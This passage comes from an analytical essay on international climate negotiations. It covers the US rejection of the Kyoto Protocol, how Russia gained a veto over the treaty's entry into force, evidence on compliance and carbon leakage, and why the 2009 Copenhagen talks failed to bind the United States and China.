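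His successor, George W. Bush, rejected the protocol within weeks of taking office. Four Republican senators, including Hagel, Craig and Roberts, had written to ask for the new administration's views. Bush (2001) replied on 13 March, in *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol*, that he opposed it because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These objections matched the two tests in the 1997 resolution. He also cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a "clear consensus" that the protocol was unfair and ineffective. The 80% seems to refer to population. The exempt countries' share of emissions was about half that, by the figures Baucus had given in the debate.

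In the same letter Bush went back on his campaign promise to limit CO2 from American power plants. His reasons were the price of electricity, energy shortages in California, incomplete science and the lack of technology for capturing the gas. On 28 March he announced that the United States would not implement Kyoto. Coon (2001) recounts this approvingly in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*.

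Kerry, who had voted with the 95–0 majority that Bush cited, was dismayed. *Kerry Decries Bush Administration Abandonment of Critical Climate Change Treaty* (Office of Senator Kerry, 2001) quotes him as saying that Bush should have been working on the protocol "to fix it, not killing it".

### Would the Senate have accepted a treaty that bound China?

The resolution probably did not keep the United States out on its own. Without it, Clinton would still have needed 67 Senate votes for Kyoto. Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats in 1997, so he would have needed 22 of them even with every Democrat on his side, and some Democrats would not have supported him. Byrd and Ford came from coal states, and Mikulski would not support a treaty that she thought would send jobs abroad. All three held these views before the vote and would have objected to a treaty that exempted China anyway.

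The vote did have some influence of its own, though. It allowed senators who doubted the science to vote with those who accepted it, and it let Bush cite a unanimous Senate in support of a position that many of the 95 did not hold. It may also have discouraged Clinton from making the case for Kyoto at home. But Kerry's protest in 2001 suggests that senators did not feel their votes committed them to opposing the protocol permanently.

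It is harder to tell whether the condition was sincere. In the game between two countries described earlier, Byrd sounded like a player who would cut emissions if China did, and Inhofe like one who would stay out regardless. But the United States had to act as a single player, and its choice depended on the 67th senator, counting from the keenest on a treaty to the most hostile. Even if Byrd was sincere, the United States would have stayed out after China agreed to cut if that senator was not.

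Even with China bound and every Democrat in favour, a treaty would have needed the votes of 40% of Senate Republicans, and the debate gives some idea of what they thought. Of the 13 who spoke or submitted statements, ten questioned whether the science justified a binding treaty, and only Chafee clearly argued for binding limits. Murkowski also had a reason for delay that did not depend on China. He cited a Stanford University modelling group's finding that the same cut in emissions would cost a fifth as much if governments acted more slowly.

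This is weak evidence, since senators who speak tend to have stronger views than those who don't. They were also discussing a draft treaty that nobody expected China to join. If China had accepted a cap, the unions and some manufacturers might have dropped their opposition, and a few Republicans might have followed them. But 22 Republicans would still have been hard to find, so a treaty that bound China would probably have fallen short too, though by a smaller margin than Kyoto.

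Foreign governments had to guess at all this, and some guessed badly. Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about why the United States stayed out. They offered them three explanations:

- Other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing.
- The Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
- Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, had given up on the Senate by the time of Kyoto and wanted a treaty that made them look good on climate.

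The explanation about Clinton and Gore had the most support among interviewees, although some strongly disputed it. Several of those who accepted it thought the administration never seriously meant to get Kyoto through the Senate. Interviewees also recalled that the American delegation insisted on returning emissions to 1990 levels until Gore arrived in Kyoto and told it to be more flexible. An American interviewee said the White House worked hard to win over developing countries because the Senate would otherwise "shred" the treaty. The same interviewee thought the administration could have moved "a few senators, but not enough".

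The interviews also gave a good deal of support to the idea that delegations suspected a bluff. One German recalled a general belief that an American president could override the Senate if he really wanted to. A Norwegian said the Europeans suspected the Americans of "hiding behind the Senate". Few interviewees believed that the Europeans had wanted to go ahead without the United States, because they had conceded so much to keep it in.

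The interviews took place about a decade after Kyoto and included no one from a developing country. They are better evidence about the White House than about the Senate. If Clinton had given up on ratification, the reason might have been the resolution itself or the opposition behind it.

Byrd later said that he had meant to strengthen the American negotiators, who could point out that Congress was watching. This is a well-known tactic: a negotiator whose legislature will accept only a narrow range of deals can sometimes get better terms, because the other side knows that anything else will fail. It may have worked on the Europeans, who gave way on emissions trading. But it gave the Americans little leverage over China, which would have no limit whether or not the United States joined. If the United States stayed out, China would face more warming and have fewer buyers for its emission credits,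 but to prevent that it would have had to accept a cap.

If the resolution turned senators against Kyoto, the private papers of senators or the White House should name some who were ready to support the treaty before July 1997 and backed away because of the vote. If it only recorded existing opposition, a private count from the spring of 1997 should already show at least 34 firm opponents. The best test of the senators' sincerity would have been a binding offer from China, which the Senate never received. Argentina's offer covered the same years as the American target, as the resolution required, but Argentina was too small for its offer to show much either way.

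Bush's decision on power plants is the most telling example of how the same politicians treated limits that had little to do with China. A steelworks can move to China, but a power station that supplies Ohio has to stay fairly close to Ohio. Limiting its emissions would still have raised electricity prices, which might have led some factories to leave, so China was not wholly irrelevant. But Bush did not cite foreign competition in his letter as a reason for refusing the limit. He thought it would cost too much and that the science was incomplete, and he would presumably have thought so whatever China did.

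## What happened to the countries that accepted limits anyway?

After Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, most other industrialised countries went ahead without the United States. Thirty-seven countries accepted binding limits that did not apply to the United States or China. Their experience is the best available test of whether going first was as dangerous as governments feared.

### How Russia gained a veto

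Ratifying early was less risky than it might seem, because a country's limit had no legal force until enough others had joined. Article 25 in the UNFCCC's text of the protocol required ratification by 55 members of the climate convention, including Annex I countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The emissions threshold was much harder to meet than the 55 ratifications, which were easy to collect because developing countries counted towards them and faced no limits.

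The UNFCCC put the United States' share of those emissions at 36.1%, Russia's at 17.4%, Japan's at 8.5% and Germany's at 7.4%. The table, calculated from the underlying tonnages, shows how much of the emissions total was left if various countries stayed out.

| Countries that stay out | Share of the rest | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Just |
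| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.2% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

At first no country, not even the United States, could block the protocol alone. After the United States left, the others had only 8.9 percentage points to spare. Russia's share was almost twice that, so it could now block the protocol by itself. Japan's share was slightly too small, so it would have needed another country to refuse too.

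On paper, Russia had strong financial reasons to ratify quickly. By 2000 its emissions were about 30% below its target, according to Henry and Sundstrom's *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (2007). Estimates from 2001 suggested it could earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year by selling the difference.

But some of President Vladimir Putin's advisers opposed it. Andrei Illarionov, his chief economic adviser, expected the economy to double within a decade and push emissions past the limit, so that Russia would have to buy allowances or stop growing. He also thought it unfair to limit Russia when China had no obligations and the United States had walked away. Economists at the American group Environmental Defense replied that even if the economy doubled, Russia's emissions would reach only 86% of its limit. Russia ended up staying well within its limit.

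Putin also had a vote to sell. Henry and Sundstrom argue that he kept other governments guessing in order to get concessions from them. Russia obtained at least two:

- In November 2001, governments let Russia count up to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year absorbed by its managed forests, equal to 121 million tonnes of CO2. UNFCCC's *Décision 12/CP.7* (2001) describes the figure in an earlier draft as an error.
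- In May 2004, the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported that the EU also dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels. Russia promised only to roughly double its gas price for industry by 2010, to about half of what western Europe was paying.

Putin said that the WTO concessions "cannot but have a positive effect" on Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Russia's decision is weak evidence about the fear of going first, because its limit was too loose to be a burden and other governments gave it concessions in return for accepting.

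### Did they keep to their limits?

Officially, every country that stayed in the protocol met its target for 2008 to 2012. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that 27 of these 36 countries emitted less than their limits. The other nine emitted more and made up the difference with credits from abroad. *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*, by the climate policy professor Michael Grubb, lists the nine as Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1% of all emissions under Kyoto limits.

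Generous rules helped some countries meet their limits. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that a clause on land clearing raised Australia's allowance by almost a third of its base-year emissions. Iceland excluded 14% of its emissions from the count under an exemption for big industrial projects in small countries.

Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year less than their limits allowed. Most of this gap came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry, which left a surplus of allowances that negotiators called "hot air". The table starts with the total gap and applies the adjustments that Shishlov and colleagues estimated, one after another.

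| Adjustment | Change (billion tonnes a year) | Margin under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Official result | | 2.4 |
| Without the "hot air" | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| Without credits for forests and land use | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| With CDM credits from projects in developing countries | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| With the United States and Canada included | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Without the Soviet collapse and the forest credits, the group would therefore have ended up very close to its limit. The financial crisis, which nobody had planned for in 1997, also helped, because a fixed cap is much easier to meet in a recession. Morel and Shishlov estimated that developed countries' annual emissions fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, just as the compliance period began.

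So compliance alone is poor evidence that the limits changed anything. According to the same study, industry in the western countries with Kyoto limits reduced its emissions per unit of output by 23% between 1990 and 2010, only slightly more than the 21% reduction in the United States and Canada. The Kyoto countries did more to change their fuels, mainly by switching from oil to gas, but some of that switching began before Kyoto.

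### Would emissions have fallen anyway?

Economists have tried to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without Kyoto. Early studies compared countries with and without targets and found that the targets lowered CO2 emissions by 7 to 10%. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, objected that emissions in developing countries were already growing faster before 1997. A simple comparison therefore counts a gap that was already opening as an effect of Kyoto.

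The study used the synthetic control method, in which each of 15 western countries is compared with a stand-in, a weighted mix of places that had no Kyoto target, either developing countries or American states. The weights add up to one and are chosen so that the mix resembles the real country as closely as possible before the protocol. Suppose the stand-in for Austria is 60% one state and 40% another, and their emissions, set at 100 in the starting year, later reach 105 and 95. Austria's predicted level without Kyoto is then 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 95 = 101. If its actual level is 97, the estimated effect of Kyoto is a cut of 4 points.

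Almer and Winkler found no significant and lasting effect in any of the 15 countries. The result was the same whether they dated the start of Kyoto's influence to 1997, to ratification or to the protocol's entry into force. The method detected the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland, so it can pick up large changes. The journal version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports the result in slightly more cautious terms, as "very little evidence" of a reduction.

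Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, reached a different answer with a newer form of the method. This version estimates the influences that affect emissions everywhere, such as fuel prices, and how strongly each country responded to them before Kyoto. It uses both to predict what emissions would have been without the protocol. Emissions in the countries that ratified were about 7% lower than predicted, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*.

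The two results are closer than they look, because a 7% effect could easily be lost in a single country's normal fluctuations and still show up in an average across many countries. American states are also an imperfect comparison after about 2008, when cheap shale gas began to replace coal there for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Comparing Europe with them would hide some of Kyoto's effect. Kyoto probably lowered its members' emissions by a few per cent, much less than the official figures suggest.

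### Did the factories leave?

If those few per cent simply moved to China, the American senators of 1997 were right about carbon leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) looked for leakage in the CO2 given off in making traded goods. It used a gravity equation, a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from such things as their size and distance, to test whether flows changed when only the importer had a Kyoto target. The paper estimated that a target raised the carbon in imports from countries without targets by around 8%.

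The 8% is the rise in the carbon in imports, not the share of the cuts that leaked. For example, a country might emit 100 million tonnes at home and import goods whose production abroad emitted another 20 million. If Kyoto lowers its home emissions by 7% and raises the carbon in its imports by 8%, the country saves 7 million tonnes at home and adds 1.6 million elsewhere, so about a quarter of the saving leaks.

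An earlier study by the same two economists, from 2012, compared 1995–2000 with 2004–2007 and reached a gloomier conclusion. According to Felbermayr (2018), it found that Kyoto reduced emissions at home but did not affect countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from producing their imports. Governments that join a treaty may differ from others in ways that also affect their emissions. The 2012 study therefore predicted Kyoto membership from whether a country and its neighbours had joined the International Criminal Court, which should not itself affect emissions.

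The timing is a problem for this finding, though. Kyoto's compliance period did not begin until 2008, so any effect in 2004–2007 must have come from early policies or from companies preparing for later ones. Chinese exports also boomed in those years, after China joined the WTO. Morel and Shishlov found that imported carbon grew relative to home emissions in every group of developed countries, including the United States and Canada, which suggests that much of the shift had little to do with limits.

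Naegele and Zaklan (2019) tested the fear more directly in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) has required European factories and power stations to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. If that cost drove production abroad, trade should have shifted in the industries that faced it. They found no evidence of such a shift in either the value of trade or the emissions from producing the traded goods.

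Their result is the better guide to what European manufacturers did, but only at the prices those manufacturers faced. Allowances were cheap for the first ten years, and governments gave many away. Prices have risen a lot since 2018, and free allowances have become scarcer. So although a modest limit did not drive the steel industry out of Europe, a strict one might still do more damage.

### Did anyone follow?

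The Norwegian economist Michael Hoel warned in 1991 that a country could make matters worse by cutting first. His argument is about bargaining, and the earlier two-country game illustrates it. In that game, a country loses 4 by cutting, and each cut gives both countries 3. If A offers a treaty under which it cuts only if B does, B gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. If A has already cut and won't go back, B gets 2 by cutting too and 3 by doing nothing, so only A cuts.

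In Hoel's model, countries choose how much to cut and then negotiate. A country that cuts early leaves the other better off if the talks fail, so the other can demand more. World emissions may end up higher than if the first country had waited. Without talks, the other country still tends to emit slightly more, because each tonne does slightly less harm in a cooler world. Total emissions then fall, but by less than the first country's cut.

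The usual reply is that early movers make clean technology cheaper for everyone else. If A's spending lowers the cost of a cut from 4 to 2.5, B gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 by cutting, whatever A does. B then has reason to cut without a treaty, so A has lost nothing by giving up the chance to trade its own cut for B's.

Solar power is the best example of this. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, Chinese factories expanded to supply the panels, and panel prices fell by more than four-fifths during the 2010s. China then installed more of them than any other country. But Kyoto did not require Germany's subsidy law, and ETS allowances were too cheap to give anyone much reason to buy solar panels, which were then among the most expensive ways to avoid a tonne of CO2. The example therefore supports going first with technology more than accepting a binding limit first.

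No large developing country accepted a limit because Europe and Japan had. This fits Hoel's prediction but doesn't prove it, since China and India had already refused in 1995 and 1997, before anyone had cut. Developing countries also couldn't easily check whether rich countries had delivered, as Brazil's delegate had demanded at Kyoto. The final accounts appeared only at the end of 2015, and they did not include the United States, the largest rich country. Grubb believes that carrying out Kyoto was crucial to the Paris Agreement that year, because it showed industrialised countries taking the lead they had promised in 1992. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence from the developing countries' side.

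### Canada leaves and Japan stops

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, after the United States, its main trading partner, had pulled out. It accepted a target of 6% below 1990 emissions, but its emissions stayed far above that. By 2011 it could comply only by buying credits, which its environment minister estimated would cost C$14 billion.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. Article 27 let a member give notice once the protocol had been in force for that member for three years, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, so it was out 16 days before the commitment period ended. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next round. Even this mild penalty was not legally binding, because Article 18 required an amendment to make it so and members never passed one. Leaving freed Canada from the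 penalty and also removed it from the compliance statistics, so the perfect compliance record covers 36 of the 37 countries with targets that ratified.

Canada's government justified its withdrawal largely by the American refusal to take part. This argument had some basis, because much of Canadian industry competes with American firms. But Grubb describes Stephen Harper's government as having given up any pretence of controlling emissions. If so, American membership might not have changed much. Norway, another oil exporter, also exceeded its limit, though by far less, and bought credits to cover the excess.

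Japan is a better example of a country that went first and regretted it. It kept buying credits throughout the compliance period and met its target, even though it closed its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. But in December 2010 it had already refused a second target. It objected that another round would cover only about a quarter of world emissions and would again leave out the United States and China. Japan may have been willing to cooperate, but not indefinitely without its main competitors, or its government may simply have been tired of paying.

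Russia also complained about the countries that had not accepted limits when it declined a second target, but Kyoto had cost it almost nothing. It also had little to gain from another round, because its surplus allowances had sold badly. Most buyers preferred credits from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM).

At Doha in December 2012, the EU, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and a few others agreed to cut their emissions to 18% below 1990 levels over 2013 to 2020. They produced only about 15% of world emissions. The targets needed acceptance by three-quarters of Kyoto's members, or 144 countries, and entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered, so these governments spent eight years carrying out limits that did not yet legally bind them.

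### How the forecasts of the time turned out

Compliance cost far less than many experts expected after Kyoto. Grubb puts the cost at less than 0.1% of GDP for the EU, and less still for Japan, which is between a quarter and a tenth of what those experts expected. Part of the reason is that the United States, which had been expected to be the biggest buyer of allowances, stayed out, and this made allowances cheaper for the countries that went ahead. A 2003 model cited in the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, estimated the cost at 0.05% of GDP for both western Europe and Japan, with the United States out and trading allowed but no "hot air".

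Forecasts of emissions were also too high. Grubb cites a 1999 Stanford comparison of 11 models, which projected that without new policies, CO2 emissions in 2010 would be 12 to 55% above 1990 levels in western Europe and 20 to 33% above in Japan. Actual emissions were about 10% below 1990 levels in western Europe and 6% above in Japan. Both were at least 20% lower than the central projections, according to Grubb. If Kyoto's effect was 7% or less, most of that gap came from the recession and bad forecasting.

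The huge job losses predicted in the Senate were never tested, because they concerned American industry under a target that would have required much deeper cuts than Europe's. Senators were right that global emissions would keep rising without limits on developing countries. Samoa was right about the size of Russia's surplus, but few countries needed it to meet their targets.

Almer and Winkler note that *The Economist* predicted in December 1997 that the US Senate would never approve the Kyoto Protocol. They also cite the economist Scott Barrett, who argued in 1998 that the protocol did little to deter countries from staying out or from breaking their limits. He was plainly right about staying out. No country formally broke its limit, but the country furthest from meeting its limit was free to leave the protocol.

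## Why did Copenhagen fail to bind the United States and China?

Kyoto's limits ran only to 2012, and governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow. Since 1997, China had overtaken the United States as the largest annual emitter of CO2, and the new American president, Barack Obama, wanted to limit his country's emissions. About 115 national leaders attended, but the conference ended with a three-page text that bound neither the United States nor China.

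### Two sets of talks

The agenda already reflected the old division between rich and developing countries. At Bali in December 2007, governments had agreed to negotiate on two tracks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). One track, begun in 2005, was for members of the Kyoto Protocol and dealt with new targets for Annex I countries after 2012. The other was for all members of the climate convention, including the United States, and covered a long-term goal, action by both rich and developing countries, money and technology. Both tracks were due to finish at Copenhagen.

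Governments could start talking under this plan without deciding whether China would have the same kind of duties as the United States. But each camp then pushed the track that suited it. Developing countries wanted new Kyoto targets above all, because no other treaty required rich countries to cut emissions. The rich countries in Kyoto were reluctant to discuss new targets without the United States and the big developing countries, and many wanted a single new treaty. The United States would not join a treaty that did not bind China, while China was defending Kyoto, which the United States had rejected.

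By June 2009 the text on the convention track was nearly 200 pages long, with thousands of brackets around disputed wording. On 14 December, halfway through the conference, African and other very poor countries, backed by the G77 and China, called for a halt to work on everything except new Kyoto targets, and negotiators lost several hours.

Developing countries were divided, though. The small island states wanted cuts from all major emitters. Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, asked for two binding treaties, an extended Kyoto and a new one alongside it. China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed any new treaty and even a formal group to discuss one.

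### What each side offered

Obama offered to cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. According to *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (Lin and Buhi, 2010), the figure came from a climate bill that the House of Representatives had passed in June by 219 votes to 212. The bill still needed 60 votes in the Senate. *The Copenhagen Challenge* (Lee and Johnston, 2010) notes that the administration had put health care first and conceded in November that Congress would not pass a climate law before the conference.

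Measuring from 2005 made Obama's offer look bigger. On EDGAR's figures for fossil CO2, a 17% cut from 2005's 5.9 billion tonnes leaves 4.9 billion, slightly less than the 5.0 billion of 1990. The Kyoto target that Clinton signed up to and Bush rejected would have limited US emissions to about 4.65 billion tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012, so Obama's offer for 2020 was weaker.

The House bill also included a charge on imports from countries without comparable limits. Such a penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said his country was "totally against it". But the threat depended on the same stalled bill as the offer. Obama could still cut emissions without the bill. On the day the conference opened, his environment agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate them under existing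 law but did not allow him to join a treaty.

China offered to cut its carbon intensity, the CO2 it emits per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. Total emissions could still rise a lot under that target. If the economy tripled over those 15 years, which takes growth of about 7.6% a year, a 40% cut in intensity would multiply emissions by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and a 45% cut by 1.65. China's fossil emissions would rise from 6.2 billion tonnes to about 10 to 11 billion.

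The target was also close to what China was already achieving. The government estimated that energy use per unit of output had fallen 13% since 2005. If that took four years, the same pace would bring a cut of about 40% by 2020. Policy was partly responsible for that pace, since the government had closed many inefficient steel, cement and coke plants, but the offer didn't require China to speed up.

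China wanted rich countries to cut their emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. For the United States, that would have meant 3.0 billion tonnes instead of 4.9 billion. But China did not offer to do more in return. Premier Wen Jiabao told the conference that China had "not attached any condition" to its own target, which China also would not make binding. The two biggest emitters thus arrived with offers that were not bids for a binding deal. The US offer depended on the Senate, and China's was unconditional.

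### Who would check China?

The United States also wanted outsiders to be able to verify what China did, which was reasonable. A country that cuts emissions only if others do needs to be able to see whether they have. An intensity target is especially hard to verify because it depends on economic figures as well as emissions. If a government overstates its economic output by 10%, its carbon intensity looks about 9% lower even though it has burned just as much coal.

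The demand for outside verification was also aimed at the Senate. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supported limits, said senators felt "burned" by countries that had broken free-trade agreements. Without verification, he said, opponents of the climate bill could more easily argue that it would send jobs abroad, a worry similar to Byrd's in 1997.

China said that it would monitor and report on its own actions, but that foreign inspection would infringe its sovereignty. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that Beijing objected because it had little control over local officials and state-run companies and did not want foreign experts to report this. The two explanations could both be true. China also had a legal argument, since the convention had never required developing countries to submit their own policies to the scrutiny that rich countries accepted.

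On 17 December the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer countries, but only if the big economies accepted "transparency". Lee and Johnston consider this a divisive tactic, meant to set poor countries against China. They point out that American and Chinese officials had been quietly discussing verification for months in more technical language. China's deputy foreign minister, He Yafei, moved somewhat towards the American position, replying that his country would consider voluntary "international exchanges" of information.

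### The last two days

By then the Danish hosts had lost the trust of many delegates. On 8 December *The Guardian* had published a leaked draft agreement that Denmark had shown to selected governments. It included a date by which developing countries' emissions would peak. Critics calculated that the draft would let rich countries emit nearly twice as much per person in 2050 as poor ones. When the Danes announced on 16 December that they would present texts of their own, developing countries objected so strongly that the conference lost most of a day. The Danes dropped the idea, and on 17 December delegates went back to the long drafts.

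That night a smaller group, including some of the leaders, asked for a few pages they could negotiate. The new draft contained targets to cut world emissions by 50% and rich countries' emissions by 80% by 2050. On the afternoon of Friday 18 December, leaders and ministers from about 25 countries met to settle the text. Rapp, Schwägerl and Traufetter reconstructed part of the meeting for the German magazine *Der Spiegel* from accidental sound recordings.

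Angela Merkel, by then Germany's chancellor, argued for the 50% cut. She said that even if rich countries stopped emitting CO2, developing countries would still have to cut. He Yafei, who represented China in Wen's place, replied, "We cannot accept it." Merkel's arithmetic was right, and it explains why China refused. World fossil emissions were 22.7 billion tonnes in the base year, 1990, so a 50% cut would leave about 11.4 billion for the whole world. China alone was emitting 10.7 billion by 2015. Brookings (2016) suggests that China opposed the target because it would have required Chinese emissions to peak within about a decade, while China was planning on a peak between 2030 and 2040.

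Fourteen years earlier, Merkel had brokered the Berlin Mandate, which exempted developing countries. At Copenhagen, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, accused China of "hypocrisy" for wanting commitments to apply only to others. China's He Yafei replied that developed countries had produced more than 80% of emissions over the past 200 years.

Obama told the meeting that progress would be hard without "mutuality", since he had to persuade Americans both to cut emissions and to send money abroad. But he then proposed trying to settle the targets elsewhere, and told Sarkozy he would not stay until the next day. He Yafei asked for a break to consult Wen. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who was chairing the meeting, allowed 40 minutes, but it never resumed.

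Wen had meanwhile joined the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa in another room. Ramesh was there, and described the meeting in The Hindu's *Hard Choices at Copenhagen*. The four leaders agreed that nobody should be able to blame them for a failure. Just afterwards, Obama walked in unannounced, looking for Wen, and named three obstacles: the global target for 2050, verification, and whether there should be a binding treaty.

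Ramesh argued that a numerical global target could limit poor countries' development, and Obama "readily conceded". Obama refused to give way on verification, and his aides and the other delegations went to a corner of the room to haggle. The Americans wanted "review" or "assessment" of China's and India's actions. Ramesh offered "international consultations" and "technical analysis". Obama thought "international consultations" sounded like talk without results, until Ramesh told him that the International Monetary Fund used the same procedure. Obama objected to the word "technical", and the four countries dropped it. In return, he agreed to a reference to national sovereignty. China's chief climate official, Xie Zhenhua, banged the table in fury, and Wen told the interpreter not to translate.

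The leaders spent much less time discussing the binding treaty. India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, said the treaty needed much more work, and Obama said he would go along with that. Ramesh wrote his account years later and gives himself a leading part, but the wording he describes is in the final text.

The table shows what governments removed in the last two days. It is based on Lin and Buhi and on an account in the Taipei Times (2009) by Mark Lynas, a British climate writer who was in the leaders' meeting with a national delegation.

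| | In drafts | In the final text |
|---|---|---|
| World emissions by 2050 | 50% cut | No figure |
| Rich countries' emissions by 2050 | 80% cut | No figure |
| Peak in world emissions | 2020 | "As soon as possible" |
| Deadline for a binding treaty | November 2010 | None |

Obama announced the deal, now called the Copenhagen Accord, and flew home. Many delegates learned of it from the internet. Rasmussen presented it to the full conference at 3 am on Saturday and gave delegates an hour to read it. Several were outraged. Tuvalu's delegate said "our future is not for sale". Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua opposed the text. Sudan's delegate compared it to the Holocaust, and many governments asked him to withdraw the comparison.

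Most countries still wanted to adopt the Accord. Spokespeople for the small island states, the African countries and the least developed countries supported it, though some thought it far too weak. The American delegate counted only "five or six" opponents. But the convention's members still had no voting rule, so a few countries could block a decision. The conference instead agreed to "take note" of the Accord, acknowledging its existence without adopting it. Countries that supported it could add their names. China's delegate questioned the legal meaning of signing up to something negotiated by a "very small group", which had included China's premier.

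### Who was to blame?

Ed Miliband, Britain's climate secretary, blamed China within days. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported his claim that China had vetoed both 2050 targets. Lynas went further, writing that China had deliberately wrecked the talks so that Western leaders would take the blame, had used Sudan as a "puppet", and had humiliated Obama by sending a junior official to meet him. He was sure there would have been a deal for environmentalists to celebrate without China.

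The recording confirms that China rejected the 50% target, with India's support. The evidence on the 80% target is testimony from Miliband and Lynas, who both blame China. Lynas described Merkel asking "Why can't we even mention our own targets?" and then giving up.

Accounts differ on why China stopped other countries from promising to cut their own emissions. Lynas thought China wanted the Accord to look feeble so that Obama would be blamed, while a British analyst he quoted thought China feared it would be asked for more in a few years' time. Lee and Johnston say instead that China and India removed every figure that might let rich countries treat the Accord as a replacement for Kyoto, which fits the two countries' behaviour on the two negotiating tracks. China probably also objected to the 80% figure itself. Once a world total is fixed, the size of the rich countries' cut determines how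 much everyone else can emit, and China thought rich countries should cut by more than 80%.

Lynas's other claims are much weaker. Sudan's delegate denounced a text that Wen had just approved, which would be odd if Sudan was acting for China. The story of the snub is also less clear than Lynas made it. Wen said in March 2010 that he had received no notification of the leaders' meeting on 17 December, according to Third World Network, an organisation that follows the talks from the developing countries' side. Rapp and colleagues likewise report that he took offence at a rumour of a meeting without him. That may explain his behaviour on Thursday night, but hardly on the whole of Friday. Prospect's *Final Copenhagen wrap-up* (2009) described China's part as more a muddle than a planned attack, which seems right given how often He Yafei had to telephone for instructions.

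Copenhagen would not have produced a binding deal even without China. The 2050 targets were only goals, and Obama could not have made even his 2020 target binding without the Senate. He also hardly fought for the 2050 targets. His chief negotiator, Todd Stern, had said in October that he did not know whether they would be in the agreement. Dialogue Earth's *Recording reveals dramatic Copenhagen closing* concluded that the United States used China and India's refusal as a chance to move towards the non-binding approach it preferred. The neutral Earth Negotiations Bulletin also named the United States as the leading advocate of letting countries choose their own pledges.

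Critics of the rich countries therefore had a good case about the size and status of the American offer, but some overstated it. The Indian magazine Down To Earth's *Copenhagen According to USA* wrongly presented a 40% cut by rich countries by 2020 as part of the deal struck at Bali, and accused those countries of sabotaging the deal. According to Lin and Buhi, the Bali plan avoided substantive goals altogether, and 40% was the cut China was asking for.

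The United States tied aid to verification, which was hard on poor countries. Ramesh said that Obama told the leaders of Bangladesh and the Maldives they would get no money unless the four big developing countries signed. The tactic partly worked, in that those four accepted outside "analysis", largely because they did not want to be blamed for a breakdown. But it did not get them to accept a limit, which would have been a much heavier burden than visits from foreign experts.

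The Danish hosts deserve some blame for the chaos. They lost a critical day over their own texts, and the secrecy gave opponents a reason to reject the Accord in the final session. Others thought a short compromise text was the only basis on which leaders could have negotiated, and the leaders did eventually ask for one. Better chairing might have got the Accord adopted, but it could hardly have got the climate bill through the Senate or persuaded China to accept the 50% target, since He Yafei understood the target and rejected it.

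Chinese and Indian officials said they had defended the right to develop and the rule that rich countries act first. This is consistent with their record, since both countries had opposed limits since Berlin, and they achieved their aim of protecting the Kyoto track. But the development argument did not require them to strike out a target that applied only to rich countries. It also suited India much better than China, because India's emissions per person were far lower.

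Fear of going first was a poor excuse for the United States and China at Copenhagen. Their leaders were in the same room and could have agreed to bind themselves on the same day, each on condition that the other did. Ramesh's account contains no such offer from either. When the subject of a binding treaty came up, India asked for delay, China did not object, and Obama agreed almost at once. However, China knew how hostile the Senate was, so an offer from Obama would have carried little weight.

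### What survived

Copenhagen collapsed in the sense that governments had spent two years working towards a binding successor to Kyoto and did not get one. The Accord had no legal force, and governments no longer had a deadline for agreeing a treaty. World Nuclear News' *Copenhagen ends in disappointment* (2009) noted that none of the five countries that drafted the Accord had a Kyoto target. The Europeans, who did have targets, were waiting elsewhere in the building while it was drafted.

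The talks themselves did not collapse, and the Accord contained more than its critics allowed:

- Governments recognised the aim of keeping warming below 2°C and agreed to consider 1.5°C in a review by 2015.
- Rich countries would submit emissions targets for 2020 by the end of January 2010, and developing countries would submit planned actions.
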